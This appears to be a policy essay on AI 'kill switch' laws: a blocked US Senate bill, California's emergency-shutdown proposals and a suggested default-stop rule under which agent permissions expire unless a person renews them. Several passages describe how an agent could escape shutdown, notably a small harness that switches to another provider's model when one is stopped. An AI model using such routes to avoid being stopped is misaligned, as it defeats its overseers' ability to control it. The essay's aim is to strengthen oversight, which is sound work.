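Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, wants companies to decide when to use the kill switch. According to News' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026), he asked the Senate on September 16 to advance his AI Emergency Button Act by unanimous consent. Rand Paul of Kentucky objected, and a single objection is enough to block such a request. Paul warned that an open-ended mandate could cover search engines and medical software. He proposed a committee to study the risks, which Kennedy rejected as a delay.

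Rand Paul's objection only stopped the Senate from passing Kennedy's bill quickly by unanimous consent. The New York Sun's *Rand Paul Spikes Kennedy's Bill To Mandate AI 'Kill Switches'* overstates the effect by reporting that Paul killed the bill. Representative Tom Kean Jr. introduced a House bill with the same name eight days later.

Kennedy accurately described a kill switch as "basically an emergency shut-off", but this kind of switch works only if somebody is still at the controls and willing to use it. A boat's lanyard, by contrast, stops the engine when the helmsman goes overboard.

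The company that holds the switch may not be willing to use it. Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the research organisation RAND, told USA Today that shutting off a data center stops all the work going on there, which exposes the company to liability and angry customers. He said that using the switch may never be rational for a company that isn't liable for the damage caused by not using it. He also doubted that officials would do better, because a shutdown has to be quick and well-founded, and the operator is better placed to meet both requirements.

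Vermeer's argument is the best reason to consider a default stop, which doesn't require anyone to make an unpopular decision. But a default stop doesn't remove the incentive to keep the agent running. A company that would lose money by pressing a stop button would also lose money by withholding a renewal, and renewing is easier to do without thinking. Liability would therefore still matter when an agent's owner profits from keeping it running.

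### California and independent verification

In 2024, Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of certain powerful models to keep the ability to carry out a full shutdown promptly, according to CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* (2026). His order of September 18, 2026 reopened the question without requiring anything of the companies. It gave state officials until November 16 to assess whether a mandatory kill switch would be feasible and effective, as Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* reports.

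The order's most useful idea is about testing. The proposal it put to the experts would have an independent organisation continually verify that the switch works, according to Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026). Salem's breakers show why that matters. The plant had a trip system, but its tests didn't show that the automatic trip would work.

Many companies that use agents seem to have the same problem. ITPro's *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'* reports that 79% of the 459 security and compliance professionals surveyed by the software company Kiteworks lacked a tested way to shut down a running agent in real time, compared with the 60% Kiteworks had forecast. A vendor's survey may not represent companies in general, and the figure combines those with no switch and those that never tested theirs. A law that required only a switch would not require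 the second group to test theirs.

The state's recommendations, released in mid-November, would require companies to have verified protocols for shutting down their models and would let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* (UA.News, relaying the Anadolu news agency) gives the conditions.

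- Officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing human control.
- They would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removes the threat.
- The order would take effect at once, and the developer could challenge it in court.
- Officials would lift it when the imminent danger had passed, and the state's emergency office would investigate.

Unlike the federal bill, this would allow the state to act before an incident. It also sets a condition for ending a shutdown, which is that the danger has passed. That is a weaker test than requiring someone to find the cause, and the system could be restarted before the investigation.

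CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* adds that the state would use the power when a company refuses to act. The experts also want companies to report critical incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days. For the July attack, a 48-hour deadline counted from OpenAI's discovery would have fallen on July 22, nine days after the attack ended.

Independent verifiers need protection from the companies they inspect. Rif Saurous of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told a California Senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories so the work continues. The experts suggest that the state consider assigning auditors itself and have the power to revoke their licences. Legislators can introduce bills from December 7, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work quickly for "real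 shutdown authority". The verifiers will take longer, because Newsom's order gives officials until May 2027 just to publish the criteria for becoming one.

### Stopping a model may not stop the agent

Most of these laws and bills apply to the model, but an agent also has a harness, the program that carries out the model's choices. Thinh Nguyen, a law professor at the University of Florida, told USA Today that a harness can be 20 to 30 lines of code running anywhere on the internet. If one company's model is shut down, the harness can send its next request to another company's model. Nguyen concluded that only shutting down the whole internet would guarantee that the agent stops.

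Charlotte Wilson of the security company Check Point told ITPro that AI runs on phones and laptops and in data centers, and that you would have to find all of it before you could shut it down.

Expiring authority partly addresses this. A bank that rejects expired credentials doesn't need to find the harness or know which model it is using, so Wilson's search is unnecessary for any service that checks for expiry. Nguyen's objection still applies to services that don't check and to accounts an agent has opened for itself.

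The Stop Rogue AI Act might be the easiest place to add such a requirement, since it concerns agents. According to ITPro, it would direct the US National Institute of Standards and Technology to develop standards and good practice for controlling them. Those standards could include human renewal, though publishing them wouldn't by itself make anyone follow them.

### What a default-stop rule would have to specify

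Default-stop rules already exist in law. US reactor law requires protection systems to fail into a safe state, and US railway law limits how long a locomotive may run before its driver must respond. The table sketches an equivalent rule for AI agents, with illustrative numbers.

| The rule must settle | Possible requirement | Nearest provision in the current texts |
|---|---|---|
| Which agents | Those that can spend money, change records or run code while nobody is watching | Revenue and computing thresholds in the AI Kill Switch Act |
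| Safe state | The operator records what stops, what continues and what takes over | "Safe state" in Article 14; backup systems in the AI Kill Switch Act |
| Interval | Short enough to keep possible harm below a stated limit, and never over 30 days | None |
| Who renews | A named person or deputy, by an act the agent can't perform | None; the texts name who may order a stop |
| Tests | Real permissions lapse, and an independent verifier counts what the agent does next | California's ongoing verification |
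| Bypasses | A second person approves; other protection is in place; the bypass ends by itself after 72 hours | None |

The interval is the hardest part of the rule to write. A single interval for every agent would be too long for some and pointless for others, so the rule could limit the harm and leave the operator to calculate the interval. Suppose the limit is £20,000, and the bank lets the payment agent make 20 payments an hour of up to £500 each. The agent could lose £10,000 an hour and would reach the limit in two hours. If the warning and the stop together take ten minutes, somebody has to renew at least once every 110 minutes. An inspector can check that calculation against the bank's settings.

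This method fails where nobody can quantify the harm, as with leaked medical records, or where a single action causes all of it. For those actions, the rule would have to require approval for each one, as Article 14 does for biometric matches.

The definition of the safe state needs the most room for judgement. The reactor rule lets a designer justify a different state, and an AI rule would need a similar exception for agents whose stopping would cause harm. An operator claiming the exception should have to name what would take over from the agent, such as a thermostat or a person on call, and show that it works. Otherwise, operators would routinely claim the exception by saying their agent is too important to stop.

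The rule should limit the number of bypasses as well as their length, because a company could otherwise renew a 72-hour bypass all year. It could also require operators to report the share of time each agent spends bypassed. If an agent were bypassed 30% of the time, the regulator would know that the interval was wrong or that the company was ignoring it.

The rule would also have to apply to different people than the current bills do. Only a few developers earn $500 million from a model, but any small business can run an agent, and a regulator could not realistically inspect every operator. It could start with operators in finance and critical infrastructure, and require companies that sell agent software to supply it with expiry switched on.

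### Cost and continuity of service

If an employee costs $60,000 a year, renewing permissions for a thousand agents every 15 minutes would take about 160 people and cost $9,600 per agent per year, which would make many agents not worth running. Eight-hour permissions would take about five people and cost $300 per agent per year, which is affordable for an agent that does useful work. A company with one agent could fit three short renewals into each day, though someone would have to be awake for the one at night.

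Businesses worry more about sudden stops. Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio told ITPro that losing a model could disrupt work overnight, and that a switch used too readily or without clear standards could cause economic harm. Darren Guccione of Keeper Security thinks smaller companies are more exposed because many depend on the same few models. The Indian Express (2026) adds that stopping AI abruptly could disrupt power grids and financial systems, and that hackers might take control of the switch.

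These are strong objections to shutting down a model that thousands of companies use, since one order would stop all their agents at once. They apply less to permissions that expire separately for each agent, because a missed renewal at one company stops only that company's agent. Such stops would be far more frequent, however, and a rule requiring every permission to be renewed through one national service would bring back the common-cause failure.

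Frequent small stops also let a company find out whether its fallback works before it loses its model in an emergency.

Barlet recommends having other models ready instead of depending on a single provider. This is sensible advice for keeping a business running, but it also gives a harness what Nguyen described, a second model to use when somebody shuts down the first. A company that follows the advice should therefore make the agent's permission independent of the model, so that switching providers doesn't extend that permission.

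Derek Bambauer, Nguyen's colleague, raised two problems that no circuit design can remove. Shutdown rules could make foreign AI systems more attractive, and a shutdown could disable AI that is defending against cyberattacks. The second problem concerns which state counts as safe. After a missed renewal, an agent that blocks intruders might keep its ability to block traffic but lose its ability to change anything else.
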